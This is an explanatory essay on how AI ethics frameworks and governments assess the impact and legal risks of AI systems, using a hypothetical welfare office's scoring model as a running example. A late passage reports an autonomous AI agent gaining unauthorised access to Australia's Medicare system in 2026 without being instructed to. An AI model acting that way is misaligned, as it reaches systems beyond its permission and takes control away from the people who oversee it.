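# Impact and risk assessment procedures for trustworthy AI systems

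## What AI ethics frameworks ask people to assess

An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system affects people and society, done before or during the system's use. Planners wrote these studies for roads and pipelines long before people wrote them for software. Since 2018, expert groups and international bodies have published AI ethics frameworks telling governments, companies and public offices to do something similar before they rely on AI.

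Some AI ethics frameworks are designed for governments to examine whether their own courts and statutes provide redress to people wronged by an AI system. Others are designed for organisations to examine a single piece of software before putting it into use. Both kinds aim to make principles usable. A principle such as "be fair" doesn't tell an organisation what to do, so the frameworks turn it into a list of questions that somebody has to answer.

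### A benefits office, and the basic terms

A hypothetical city benefits office in an EU country receives 20,000 welfare applications a year. It gives 2,000 of them an extra check, in which a caseworker asks for payslips, bank statements or a lease and compares them with the form. The check takes four weeks on average, and the office withholds payment until it ends. Caseworkers currently choose 1,500 of these files based on experience and instinct, and the other 500 at random.

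The office is considering using a model to choose which applications to check. A software company built it from the office's records of five years of checks. The model gives each new application a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error that leads to overpayment. It uses declared income, rent, household size, age, work history, postcode and earlier claims, but not nationality or ethnicity. Each week the software would list the highest-scoring tenth of new applications, and that list would replace both the caseworkers' picks and the random draw.

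Caseworkers would open every file on the list and see its score, but not the reasons for it. They could remove a file from the list if they recorded why. Otherwise they would run the check and then decide themselves whether to pay in full, pay less or refuse. The model would largely determine who has to wait for a decision, but not who is eligible.

The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The benefits office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. *Affected people* are those whom a system makes decisions about or otherwise affects, whether or not they use it. Here they are primarily the applicants, but also the partners and children who live on the same payment and the caseworkers whose weekly schedules the list would change.

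*Harm* is damage to a person, a group, an institution or the environment, such as a family falling behind on rent because a payment was delayed. A *hazard* is a feature or event that could lead to harm. If caseworkers in past years mostly checked people from two districts, the records of those checks are a hazard because a model trained on them may learn to focus on the same districts. *Risk* is a possible harm considered together with its *likelihood*, the chance that it happens, and its *severity*, how bad it would be for the people affected. An eviction is more severe than a late phone bill, and probably less likely. In ordinary speech "risk" covers all of these, which causes confusion in assessments. A team that lists "biased data" as a risk has named a hazard without identifying who could be harmed.

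### Three assessments at the level of a country

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) makes twenty recommendations for a "Good AI Society", beginning with three assessments. A committee of twelve experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote them for national and European policy makers, though other groups would lead some of the work.

Floridi and colleagues recommend that governments assess whether existing institutions, such as the civil courts, can provide redress (correction or compensation) for the mistakes and harms of AI systems. This includes checking whether there is a lasting and widely accepted basis for liability, from the design stage onwards. Where institutions lack the capacity, a later recommendation is to create new mechanisms, including an AI ombudsperson to oversee audits of allegedly unfair uses, a guided complaints process like a Freedom of Information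 request, and compulsory liability insurance for certain classes of product.

Another assessment covers which tasks and decisions people should not hand to an AI system. The committee called for participatory methods so that specialists would not settle this among themselves. Elsewhere in the list, it suggested opinion polls, focus groups and simulated ethical dilemmas to learn what the public thinks. This reflects the committee's idea of "decide-to-delegate", which holds that people should keep the power to choose which decisions they give away and to take them back.

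The remaining assessment is the vaguest. It asks governments to judge whether current regulation is grounded enough in ethics to keep pace with the technology. The reasoning seems to be that a rule for one product may not fit the next, whereas a principle can still guide unforeseen cases, and the committee does suggest a framework of key principles for urgent or unanticipated problems. It also held that obeying the law is necessary but far from sufficient, just as playing by the rules is not the same as playing well. For judging what more is needed, it offered five principles, distilled from 47 in six earlier documents: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. Two careful reviewers could still disagree about whether a statute is grounded enough in these principles.

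None of the three assessments is designed to reject AI. Floridi and colleagues also count underuse as a loss, and warn that fear or clumsy regulation may deprive a society of real benefits. They do not specify a procedure, however. They give each assessment a few sentences, with no timetable and no named body to carry it out.

### From the country to the single system

The five principles travelled quickly. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up in June 2018, adopted them in its draft guidelines that December and credited AI4People for them. More than 500 comments on the draft followed. In the final version of April 2019, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and has to meet seven requirements:

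- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Unlike AI4People, the group also wrote a list of questions that an organisation could use to check a particular system against the requirements. Over 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of the list, according to the European Commission's page on the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the group held fifty in-depth interviews with companies before it published the finished *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020).

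An organisation that follows the list starts with a separate assessment of fundamental rights, which Article 27 of the EU AI Act has since made a legal duty for certain deployers. It then gathers a team from several disciplines to work through the questions requirement by requirement. Many questions come in pairs, one about a danger and one about what the organisation has done about it. One pair covers whether users could come to over-rely on the system and what procedures prevent that. Other questions concern preparation, such as whether the people who oversee the system have had specific training and can stop it safely, and whether the organisation has defined the risks for each use and keeps measuring them. Over-reliance is a possible problem at the benefits office, because a caseworker who sees a score of 94 before reading the file may read it differently.

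The assessment list from the High-Level Expert Group on AI has two weaknesses. First, it is a self-assessment. Organisations may take the parts they find relevant and add others, nobody outside has to see the answers, and the group explicitly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Second, the group's examples of who might fill in the list include developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff, lawyers and managers, but not the people about whom the system decides. The group does encourage organisations to involve all relevant stakeholders.

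In 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took the idea beyond Europe by adopting a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They agreed that states should introduce frameworks for impact assessment covering human rights, labour rights, the environment, and ethical and social consequences, with particular attention to people in vulnerable situations. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a working tool for officials who buy AI systems on behalf of governments. It makes sense to focus on these officials because purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services, and officials can still reject a system at that stage.

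The tool has two parts. In the scoping part, officials describe the system and its purpose and ask whether automation is the best solution. They rule out social scoring and mass surveillance, which the Recommendation forbids, assign responsibilities, and plan how to involve the people the system will affect. The benefits office would have to explain at this stage why a score on a welfare application is not social scoring. In the longer part, officials go through the UNESCO principles one at a time. For each, they record the existing safeguards, then the good and bad effects the system may have where they mean to use it.

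UNESCO concedes that buyers often cannot answer all of these questions. It advises them to answer what they can and send the rest to bidders as part of the tender, where the replies can help decide who wins the contract. How much a buyer can answer depends largely on who holds the data. The benefits office owns its case files, so it could answer most of the privacy questions and some of those on data quality. For questions about how the model works, it would depend on the software company, which has a commercial interest in the answers. UNESCO wants the team to start the assessment before the purchase, continue during it, and review the answers regularly once the system is running. It also encourages public bodies to publish the result.

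### Who examines what

UNESCO also offers governments a method for assessing how ready their laws and institutions are for AI. The frameworks therefore call for assessments at two levels, which people often confuse.

| | A country's laws and institutions | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this country prevent and repair the harms of AI? | What would this system do, to whom, in this place? |
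| Who carries it out | Governments, with industry, civil society and the public | The deployer or the provider, with lawyers, technical staff, front-line workers and affected people |
| When | As technology and law change, whether or not anyone is buying a system | Before purchase or release, and again during use |
| What can follow | New statutes, complaint bodies or liability rules | A changed design, contract terms, or a decision not to use the system |

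An organisation's own assessment and a national review cannot replace each other. The benefits office may write in its assessment that applicants can appeal, but whether an appeal body can obtain the score and has the skill to question it depends on the country, and the office can do little to change that. A national review will not find that a model in one city relies on postcodes. Both levels need to assess which decisions to delegate to machines. Even if a legislature forbids machines to refuse welfare payments, the office still has to decide whether a machine should choose who gets checked.

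### Where the form came from

The best-known precedent for assessing single systems is the environmental impact assessment, which US law has required for major federal projects since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares how different kinds of impact assessment work. Environmental assessments centre on comparing a project's effects with a baseline. For example, assessors estimate how much pollution a river would carry with the project and how much it would carry without it. Chemists, biologists and archaeologists each contribute part of the assessment. The developer gives the account of the project's effects, and a public agency judges it and can demand changes.

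Court challenges also changed what assessments cover. For a long time, environmental assessments overlooked the fact that harmful projects tended to be built in poor and already polluted neighbourhoods. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes how residents and campaigners used their procedural rights to challenge these assessments as incomplete, until an executive order told agencies to consider environmental justice. Assessors then began to study harms they had previously left out. The paper concludes that who may challenge an assessment matters more than which headings the form contains.

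Privacy impact assessments still involve a written study, but outsiders mostly no longer judge it. According to Metcalf and colleagues, an agency assesses its own effects on privacy and then declares that assessment adequate, although it may face fines or lawsuits later if data leaks. The data protection impact assessment in EU law is one type of privacy impact assessment.

Human rights impact assessments also start from a baseline, which is how far people in a place already enjoy a given right, and then assess how a project would change that. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) cites the 2011 United Nations guiding principles on business and human rights for this form of assessment. It treats human rights and privacy assessments as the two models for the assessment in the AI Act. Companies mostly commission these human rights studies themselves, as Facebook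 and Google have done according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. The company also chooses which findings to act on. Defenders of the practice reply that the public judges companies too, through criticism and boycotts. That may restrain a famous brand, but welfare applicants probably can't boycott a benefits office.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how a policy would affect protected groups before they adopt it, and people can take them to court if they do not. For a long time, officials documented this in equality impact assessments. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) recommends such an assessment for new decision-support systems in the public sector, possibly combined with the data protection impact assessment.

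The algorithmic impact assessment draws on all of these. The AI Now Institute, a research body in New York, published an influential proposal for one in 2018. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) traces the proposal to the environmental impact statement, which brings the public, outside experts and policy makers into one process. AI Now wanted people to learn what an agency's algorithm could do and to be able to object if it treated them unfairly, so its proposal kept the public's role. It was less certain whether the proposal would also keep an independent judge of the results. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) identifies ten components that all established impact assessments share, including an event that triggers the assessment, public consultation, a body that judges the result, and redress. No algorithmic version at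 the time adequately addressed all ten.

All these forms have also passed on a measurement problem, which is that assessors measure impacts as stand-ins for harms. An environmental assessor measures toxins in groundwater, while the harm is a sick child. In Data & Society's hiring example, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that somebody unfairly misses out on a job. The benefits office could easily count how many applicants in each district were put on the list despite a flawless form. That count would be useful, but it wouldn't measure what four weeks without money does to a household. Better accuracy wouldn't remove the problem either, because systems can also do harm when they work exactly as specified. If every application on the list did contain an error, each of those households would still wait for its payment, including the one that got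 its rent wrong by six euros.

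## Does existing law cover the harm, and can it be put right?

A household that waits four weeks for money it was entitled to has been harmed, but it may have no legal claim. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law before public offices began scoring applications. A *gap analysis* compares the harms AI may cause with existing laws and enforcement. It can lead to clearer guidance, an amended definition, more money for a regulator or, less often, a new statute.

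AI4People asked governments for such a review but did not specify a method. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), by Australia's Productivity Commission, sets out a procedure. The Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic and social policy, examined AI as part of an inquiry into slow productivity growth. This probably explains why it wants to reduce harm with as few new rules as possible.

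### The steps of a gap analysis

Reviewers first find out how people in a field use AI now, or probably will soon, and ask whether each use raises the risk of serious harm above what it would be without AI. This comparison matters because many of the harms people fear from AI already happen without it. The benefits office would run as many checks with the model as it does now, so the model wouldn't add to waiting overall, but it would change who waits. Caseworkers' hunches vary and the random draw can pick anyone, whereas the model would apply one pattern to every application. Someone whose irregular work history and postcode fit that pattern could be selected for a check every time they apply.

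The choice of baseline can also hide a harm. If caseworkers have over-checked two districts for years, a model that does the same adds little risk by this test. The Commission partly guards against this by telling reviewers to ask whether AI exposes existing flaws in the legal framework.

Reviewers then work out who can influence the risk. The software company chose which facts about an applicant the model uses. The office decided to withhold payment during a check, and it could drop the random draw. Caseworkers can take a file off the list. The legislature could order the office to pay while it checks. This would remove most of the harm without changing the software, but reviewers would miss this option if they looked only at the model.

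The reviewers consider the law only after this. An existing rule may already cover the risk and need only better guidance or firmer enforcement. The Commission suggests asking whether AI makes the rule harder to enforce, whether automation weakens laws written for workers or operators, and whether regulators have the skills they need. For example, a rule that requires a caseworker to give reasons for picking a file may not apply to a list that software draws up.

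Where existing rules fall short, the Commission would amend them before writing new ones. If new law is still necessary, it should be technology-neutral, meaning it targets the harm whatever tool causes it. A ban on using AI to discriminate against job applicants would not cover an employer who did so with a spreadsheet, and it would become outdated. The Commission calls AI-specific rules a "last resort", for uses where legislators cannot adapt existing frameworks and neutral rules are unworkable or too weak. It accepts that such cases exist. Australia regulates the design of imported cars directly because it judged that more general rules would not deal with design defects.

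The Commission sorts the gaps into four kinds, each with its own response.

| Kind of gap | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a harm, or makes a rare one common | Sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent | A neutral offence: in 2024 Australia criminalised sharing such images, real or fake |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Uncertainty over who is the "manufacturer" of an AI product | Amend the definition |
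| The law applies, but AI makes breaches far more likely | Fraud | More enforcement or higher penalties |
| The law applies, but liability is hard to establish | An opaque model makes it hard to prove what caused the harm | Find out which laws need changing, case by case |

The Commission wants each field's existing regulator to do the work with policy departments and Australia's new AI Safety Institute, and to consult consumers, industry and outside experts. This is sensible because a medicines regulator knows things about hospitals that an AI ministry would have to learn, but it also means that regulators partly assess their own work.

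### A finished review: medical software

The Australian government set aside just under 40 million Australian dollars over five years for safe AI policy, including reviews of existing law. By December 2025 the Commission knew of three completed reviews: one by the health department, one by the Treasury on consumer law, and one by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The Commission called the TGA's review particularly rigorous and offered it as a template.

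In 2024, the TGA examined whether its law could handle medical software that uses AI. It met with industry, clinicians and consumers, and received 53 responses to a public consultation, according to *TGA publishes consultation findings* (Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues, 2025). The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the framework is "largely appropriate". Australian law classifies a medical device mainly by what it is for and who will use it, regardless of the technology it uses, and the TGA saw no reason to write separate rules for different kinds of AI.

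Many of the problems it found were about wording. Software developers did not see themselves as "manufacturers". People were unsure who counts as the "sponsor", the party with legal duties for a product in Australia, when a foreign company offers software through an Australian platform. The offences in the Act apply to a "person" who does something forbidden. If a deployed system does the forbidden thing without the deployer's knowledge, the wording may not put responsibility on the right party.

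Developers of digital scribes, programs that write up a clinician's notes, say that a scribe only summarises and is therefore not a medical device. But users told the TGA that scribes often propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. A scribe that does this appears to meet the legal definition of a medical device, which needs approval before anyone supplies it, so some companies may already be breaking the law. A new statute on medical AI would not have helped much, because existing law seems to cover the risk. The law was not being enforced, and developers either did not know or did not accept that it applied to them.

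The review also found weaknesses in the rules themselves. In 2021 Australia excluded fifteen kinds of software from device regulation, and the TGA now says the exclusion for digital mental health tools is no longer appropriate and needs urgent review. Software that predicts how a patient's illness will develop counts as low risk, so no independent body has to assess it first, even though its predictions increasingly determine who gets treatment. The TGA decided to leave that rule unchanged until more evidence is available and other countries consider the same change. It also found that its own website was so badly organised that people needed a search engine to locate the guidance, and that many compliance problems arose because people couldn't find information where they looked for it.

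The Commission wants future reviews that use this template to also explain how the different parts of a legal framework already deal with AI harms, name the harm that each proposed change would address, and say what kind of change to consider and who should take the next step. Many of the TGA's findings recommend further review, and without those details a gap analysis can lead to little besides more analysis. The TGA's analysis did lead to action. The TGA has since published guidance on when AI counts as a medical device and made medical software one of its twelve enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to *Healthcare software* by the law firm Clayton Utz.

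The TGA also reviewed only one statute, so its findings were easy to connect to particular provisions. This approach would work less well for the benefits office, because welfare law, data protection law and equality law all apply to the list of applicants. Three regulators could each conclude that their own statute is adequate while an applicant still has no remedy.

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (2023) covers a whole country. A national team answers questions about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, and the answers go into a country report with recommendations. The assessment should reveal whether any public body has the staff to audit a model, which a review of welfare law could easily miss. The methodology is too broad to settle whether a particular applicant could appeal.

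### Surveying a thousand documents with a language model

Researchers have also tried to survey AI rules by machine. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps an archive of AI-related laws, standards and policies called AGORA. It held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024, according to *Introducing AGORA*, and has since grown to about 1,000. A team at MIT has sorted the risks of AI into a taxonomy, published in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Combining the two lets researchers assess how well each document covers each risk.

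*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that used a language model to classify legal documents. The researchers compared the ratings of five language models with those of six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET describes, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it classify more than 950. CSET's page of the same name (2026) dates the enlarged version to April 2026. For that version, the team replaced its five-point scale with three grades (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident, according to a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

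Testing on six documents is enough to weed out a bad model, but it reveals little about how often a good one errs over a thousand. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) gives some idea of the possible error, though it used a different set-up and so does not measure the accuracy of the MIT map. Its human annotators largely agreed with one another when they scored AI safety documents, while the language model's scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale. The paper suggests that the model lacked worked examples and a detailed scoring guide. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on its own systematic validation and relies on spot checks in the meantime.

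The least covered risks in the current map are the welfare and rights of AI systems, dangers from interactions between AI systems, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Security flaws, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency get the most attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the well-covered risks may be those that fit established regulatory concepts. This seems plausible, because officials have decades of experience with privacy and very little with interacting AI systems.

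"Governance failure" also ranked near the top, but that result is unusable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the language model does not classify this category reliably enough. More generally, the model tends to label a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains governance-related language. Most of the archive consists of English-language documents from the US government, the majority of them federal. The benefits office is in an EU country, so it could learn very little about its own legal position from the map.

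### Why a mention is not protection

A document can discuss a harm at length without protecting anyone from it, for example because it never became law. A bill on algorithmic discrimination that died in committee can still be graded "good coverage". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only 43% of the documents that the language model classed as being of a legally binding type are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals.

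An enacted law may also lack a means of enforcement. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 AI governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk. An instrument scored zero if it ignored the risk, one if it mentioned it, two if it contained some measures against it, and three if it also proposed ways to enforce those measures. The average was 0.64. Almost all the threes went to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, and no voluntary framework or corporate policy earned one. The scores are one person's judgements, and Franklin points out that even a three reflects what a law is meant to do, not whether it works.

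A blank on the map can also mislead, because AGORA collects documents that directly address AI. It excludes equality statutes from the 1970s and welfare codes that set deadlines for payment, although either might help a wronged applicant more than a national AI strategy would. A blank may therefore mean only that nobody has written an AI-specific rule. The Productivity Commission might welcome that, provided that general law covers the harm. Checking whether it does means reading the law from the position of somebody who needs its protection.

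### One applicant looks for redress

Suppose a woman applies for benefits and fills in her form correctly. The model gives her a high score, she appears on the weekly list, and a caseworker asks for her payslips and lease. The check finds nothing wrong, and the office pays her in full, four weeks late. By then she has missed a rent payment and owes her landlord a late fee.

She first has to learn that software was involved. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the office to tell people how it uses their data. Stronger duties, including giving information about the logic involved, apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. The office could argue that its processing is not solely automated because a caseworker opens every file and may remove it from the list. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the scope for that argument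 in the 2023 SCHUFA case, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Whether caseworkers draw strongly on this list is a question of fact, but if they remove only five of 2,000 files a year, they fairly clearly do. The office could still argue that a four-week delay isn't significant enough.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The consultant Neely (2026) explains in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that, according to official guidance, the rule still applies when a human checks the decision. This makes it broader than the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a privacy policy would tell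 this woman only that a program is in use, not that it had picked her. She could not tell from the letter asking for her payslips either, because it looks exactly like the one that applicants in the random draw used to get.

If she finds out and asks why, the caseworker cannot tell her, because the caseworker sees only the score. The software company may know more but refuse to explain, citing trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the two interests. The ruling would help her a great deal, but only if she has already established that she was subject to an automated decision. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation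 of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision, although the EU has delayed the Act's main duties for such systems.

It is even harder for her to prove that the selection was unlawful, because her flawless form shows only that the check was unnecessary. Even if half the files on the list contained errors, which would be a very good result, the office would still check 1,000 households a year unnecessarily. To show that the model treats her district unfairly, she needs to know how often listed files from there turn out to have no errors, compared with listed files from elsewhere, and only the office has those figures. She also needs to know how many errors applicants with low scores make. Nobody would know this under the current plan, because the office would stop the random draw on the day it switched the model on. It would then lose its best evidence, which comes from the only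 checks on people whom neither software nor a caseworker had singled out.

She would also have trouble proving causation, because the office already checks one application in ten and could say that a caseworker might well have picked her anyway.

She then needs somewhere to take the complaint. An appeal body that reviews decisions on entitlement may have nothing to review, since the office granted her claim in full. The data protection authority can examine how the office used her data, an equality body can look at the pattern across districts, and an ombudsman can criticise the delay, but each would examine only part of what happened. A court could perhaps examine all of it, but going to court would cost far more than one late fee. A joint claim by several hundred applicants would make more sense, if national law allows one and the applicants can find each other.

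If she wins, the GDPR provides compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of the regulation, so she could in principle recover the late fee. Compensating her would not help the next applicant from her district. For that, an authority or a court would have to order the office to change the model or stop using it. AI4People's proposal for an ombudsperson who oversees audits looks most useful here, because the ombudsperson could obtain the figures she cannot get and deal with the cause as well as her complaint.

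British lawyers had already found a similar pattern in 2023, when AWO, a data rights agency, prepared *Effective Protection against AI Harms* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. AWO examined the legal protection available in hypothetical cases, including ones involving an employer, a mortgage lender and a government chatbot that gives benefits advice. It concluded that people would often lack effective protection even where they had legal rights, because they might never learn that AI had played a part, regulators were short of powers, resources and information, and going to court was expensive and risky. These were lawyers' predictions about invented cases, so they indicate where claims would probably fail but not how often claims do fail. They are still useful because court statistics leave out people who never discover what happened to them.

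### Who pays: liability law in the EU

The applicant could also try to hold the software company liable. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which had long been disputed. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

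These rules address evidence problems like hers, but they do not cover her loss. The directive compensates death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A late fee without an injury is pure economic loss, which the directive leaves to national law, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy. If the four weeks without money had made her clinically depressed, she might have a claim against the company. The benefits office would normally not be liable under the directive, because it did not make the software.

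In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help with other claims, in which national law requires the victim to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output, but it would not have created a new ground for compensation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The applicant therefore depends on her country's ordinary rules on the liability of public bodies, and she may have to prove fault and causation herself, using records that the office and the company hold.

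### Should governments finish the reviews first?

The Productivity Commission wants governments to complete their gap analyses before they consider any economy-wide AI law. It mainly criticised an Australian proposal from September 2024 to make ten "guardrails" mandatory for high-risk uses. The guardrails cover matters such as testing, risk planning and transparency. The Commission thought they were good voluntary guidance, but argued that as law they would not account for what existing rules already do. Makers of medical devices, for example, already have to meet similar requirements and would face extra costs without any gain in safety. The Commission also objected that the guardrails prescribe processes instead of forbidding the harm itself.

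The Commission also argues that new, untested rules create uncertainty because they may overlap with old ones until courts sort them out. An industry association told the inquiry that unfinished legislation had already produced a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. There was also no international model to copy. Among the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the Commission found that jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the group's GDP, while those with no AI-specific law in force produced about 49%.

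Critics reply that harm will occur before the reviews end. Many participants in the inquiry said that AI is developing too fast to delay dedicated legislation. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* submission supports gap analysis, but the Council had reservations about pausing the guardrails in the meantime. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed a fast, high-level gap analysis alongside the guardrails. ADM+S, another research centre, said that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are "extremely difficult" to apply without an overarching AI law to support them.

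The Commission answered that guardrails written alongside the reviews would lack the information the reviews are meant to provide. On opacity, it said that liability problems vary too much for one set of rules, because liability is not hard to establish in some high-risk uses and the guardrails would not be enough in others. It also said that gap analysis would in some respects protect people faster, because it prompts regulators to apply laws already in force, and the digital scribes are a fair example of this.

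Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how quickly a government can respond. An autonomous OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare system in June, and the government announced an urgent review of AI governance and law in September, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). The prime minister's department (PM&C) examined the incident, the government's response, and the relevant regulation and criminal offences in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*. By 10 November, less than seven weeks after the announcement, the findings were public and the government had accepted all 18 recommendations.

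A narrow review can thus be very quick, but the steps that follow are slower. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that officials are asked to consider rules on incident reporting, but that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The TGA took longer over its much broader review and then planned further consultations through 2025 and 2026. In both cases, the delay that matters to affected people falls largely between finding a gap and closing it, and a government that skipped the review would still face much of that delay.

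Australia's government has meanwhile moved some way towards AI-specific rules. It announced an AI safety regulator on the day it released the rapid review, as reported in The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the Commission had called such rules a last resort. The government also intends to legislate national AI standards in early 2027, and Neely describes its first proposals as covering large data centres and safety conditions for training the most advanced models. This could be read as vindicating the critics. It also fits the Commission's own test reasonably well, because criminal offences that depend on a person's intent are poorly suited to an agent that breaks into a government system without anyone having told it to.

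The Commission's order of work seems right for most of the harms in this section, but the critics have the stronger argument on records. The applicant's claims under data protection, equality and liability law all depend on much the same facts: who was listed, with what score, what the caseworker did, and what the check found. A legislature could require public offices to keep and disclose records of these facts before deciding which statute should compensate her. It could make the duty technology-neutral by applying it to caseworkers' hunches as well. Before any such law is passed, the benefits office can continue to select some of its checks at random.

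## Which decisions should stay with people

Even if the applicant could recover every euro she lost, the city would still have to decide whether software should choose households for checks. This is a question about *delegation*, which means handing all or part of a task or decision to an AI system. AI4People recommended that governments work with the public to decide which tasks nobody should delegate.

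### Choosing what to hand over, and taking it back

Floridi and colleagues started from medical ethics, in which autonomy means that patients make their own decisions about treatment. Patients usually lose this power involuntarily, when they no longer have the mental capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI give up some of their decisions willingly. This reasoning underlies the "decide-to-delegate" model, which Floridi and colleagues also called "meta-autonomy". People hand over a decision when a benefit such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, and they can always take it back, as when a pilot turns off the autopilot and flies the plane.

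The pilot example suits the argument a little too well, because the pilot delegates, watches the result, can take over, and faces the same danger as the passengers. At the benefits office, managers would delegate, caseworkers would watch, and applicants would bear the consequences and could not switch the model off. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that people do not have equal power to decide, but they do not settle whose choice should count. A city council that voted on the list after hearing from applicants would come closer to their model of delegation than a manager who signed a purchase order.

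Taking a decision back from a model can also be hard. If the office wants to stop using the model after five years, it may have already cut the staff time once spent choosing files. Newer caseworkers will never have chosen one, and without a random draw nobody will know what the model has been missing. Floridi and colleagues warn that harms may become entrenched as people delegate more functions. Before it starts using the model, the office can check whether it could take the decision back by asking who could stop the model, on what evidence, and how caseworkers would choose files the following week.

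Decide-to-delegate is a procedure, so it doesn't identify which tasks should stay with people. A society could follow it and still hand murder trials over to AI, provided it kept the power to reverse that decision. Ruling out a task requires some further reason.

### Four reasons to keep a task, and a reply

One reason to leave a decision with people is that otherwise nobody could answer for the outcome. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The developer did not foresee the result, the user did not control it, and blaming software makes no sense. Floridi and colleagues worry about a "black box" mentality, in which people treat a system as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond control, even in everyday decisions about parole or credit.

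At the benefits office, however, the gap would mostly be organisational. The city could name an official who answers for the list, give her access to the reasons behind the scores, and let her suspend the model. Human institutions have the same problem, since a committee can refuse somebody a payment without any member feeling responsible. The objection therefore rules out delegating a task while nobody is answerable for it. It would rule out delegating the task at all only where no official could understand or control the system well enough to answer for it honestly.

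Another reason is that people deserve to have another person consider their case. A caseworker can understand what losing a home means, listen to an excuse nobody anticipated, and make an exception. The objection to automating such a decision is about how the office treats the applicant, so it would stand even if the result were correct.

Applicants can't expect a person's attention at every step. The random draw picks people without considering them, but few would feel wronged by it, because it implies nothing about them. A high score implies that the applicant resembles people whose forms were wrong. At that point it seems fair for the applicant to ask for a person's attention, and the claim is stronger still before the office withholds money. The caseworker also has to review the file carefully, because a twenty-second glance gives the applicant very little that software could not.

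Some harms cannot be undone. The office can pay four weeks' arrears, but it cannot restore a tenancy that ended in the meantime. Under the AI Act, when the European Commission considers adding a use to the list of high-risk systems, it must weigh how easily people can reverse the outcome, and it may not count damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The amended text, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also requires the Commission to consider whether people can opt out and how much power the deployer has over them.

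Irreversibility alone doesn't favour people over machines, though, because an eviction that follows a caseworker's mistake is just as final. The objection needs another premise, for example that a person would hesitate before a drastic step, or that a model would repeat one error across hundreds of files before anyone noticed. Such repeated errors seem quite plausible for a list that applies one pattern to 20,000 applications. But this reason for keeping the selection with caseworkers would largely disappear if the office paid applicants during the check.

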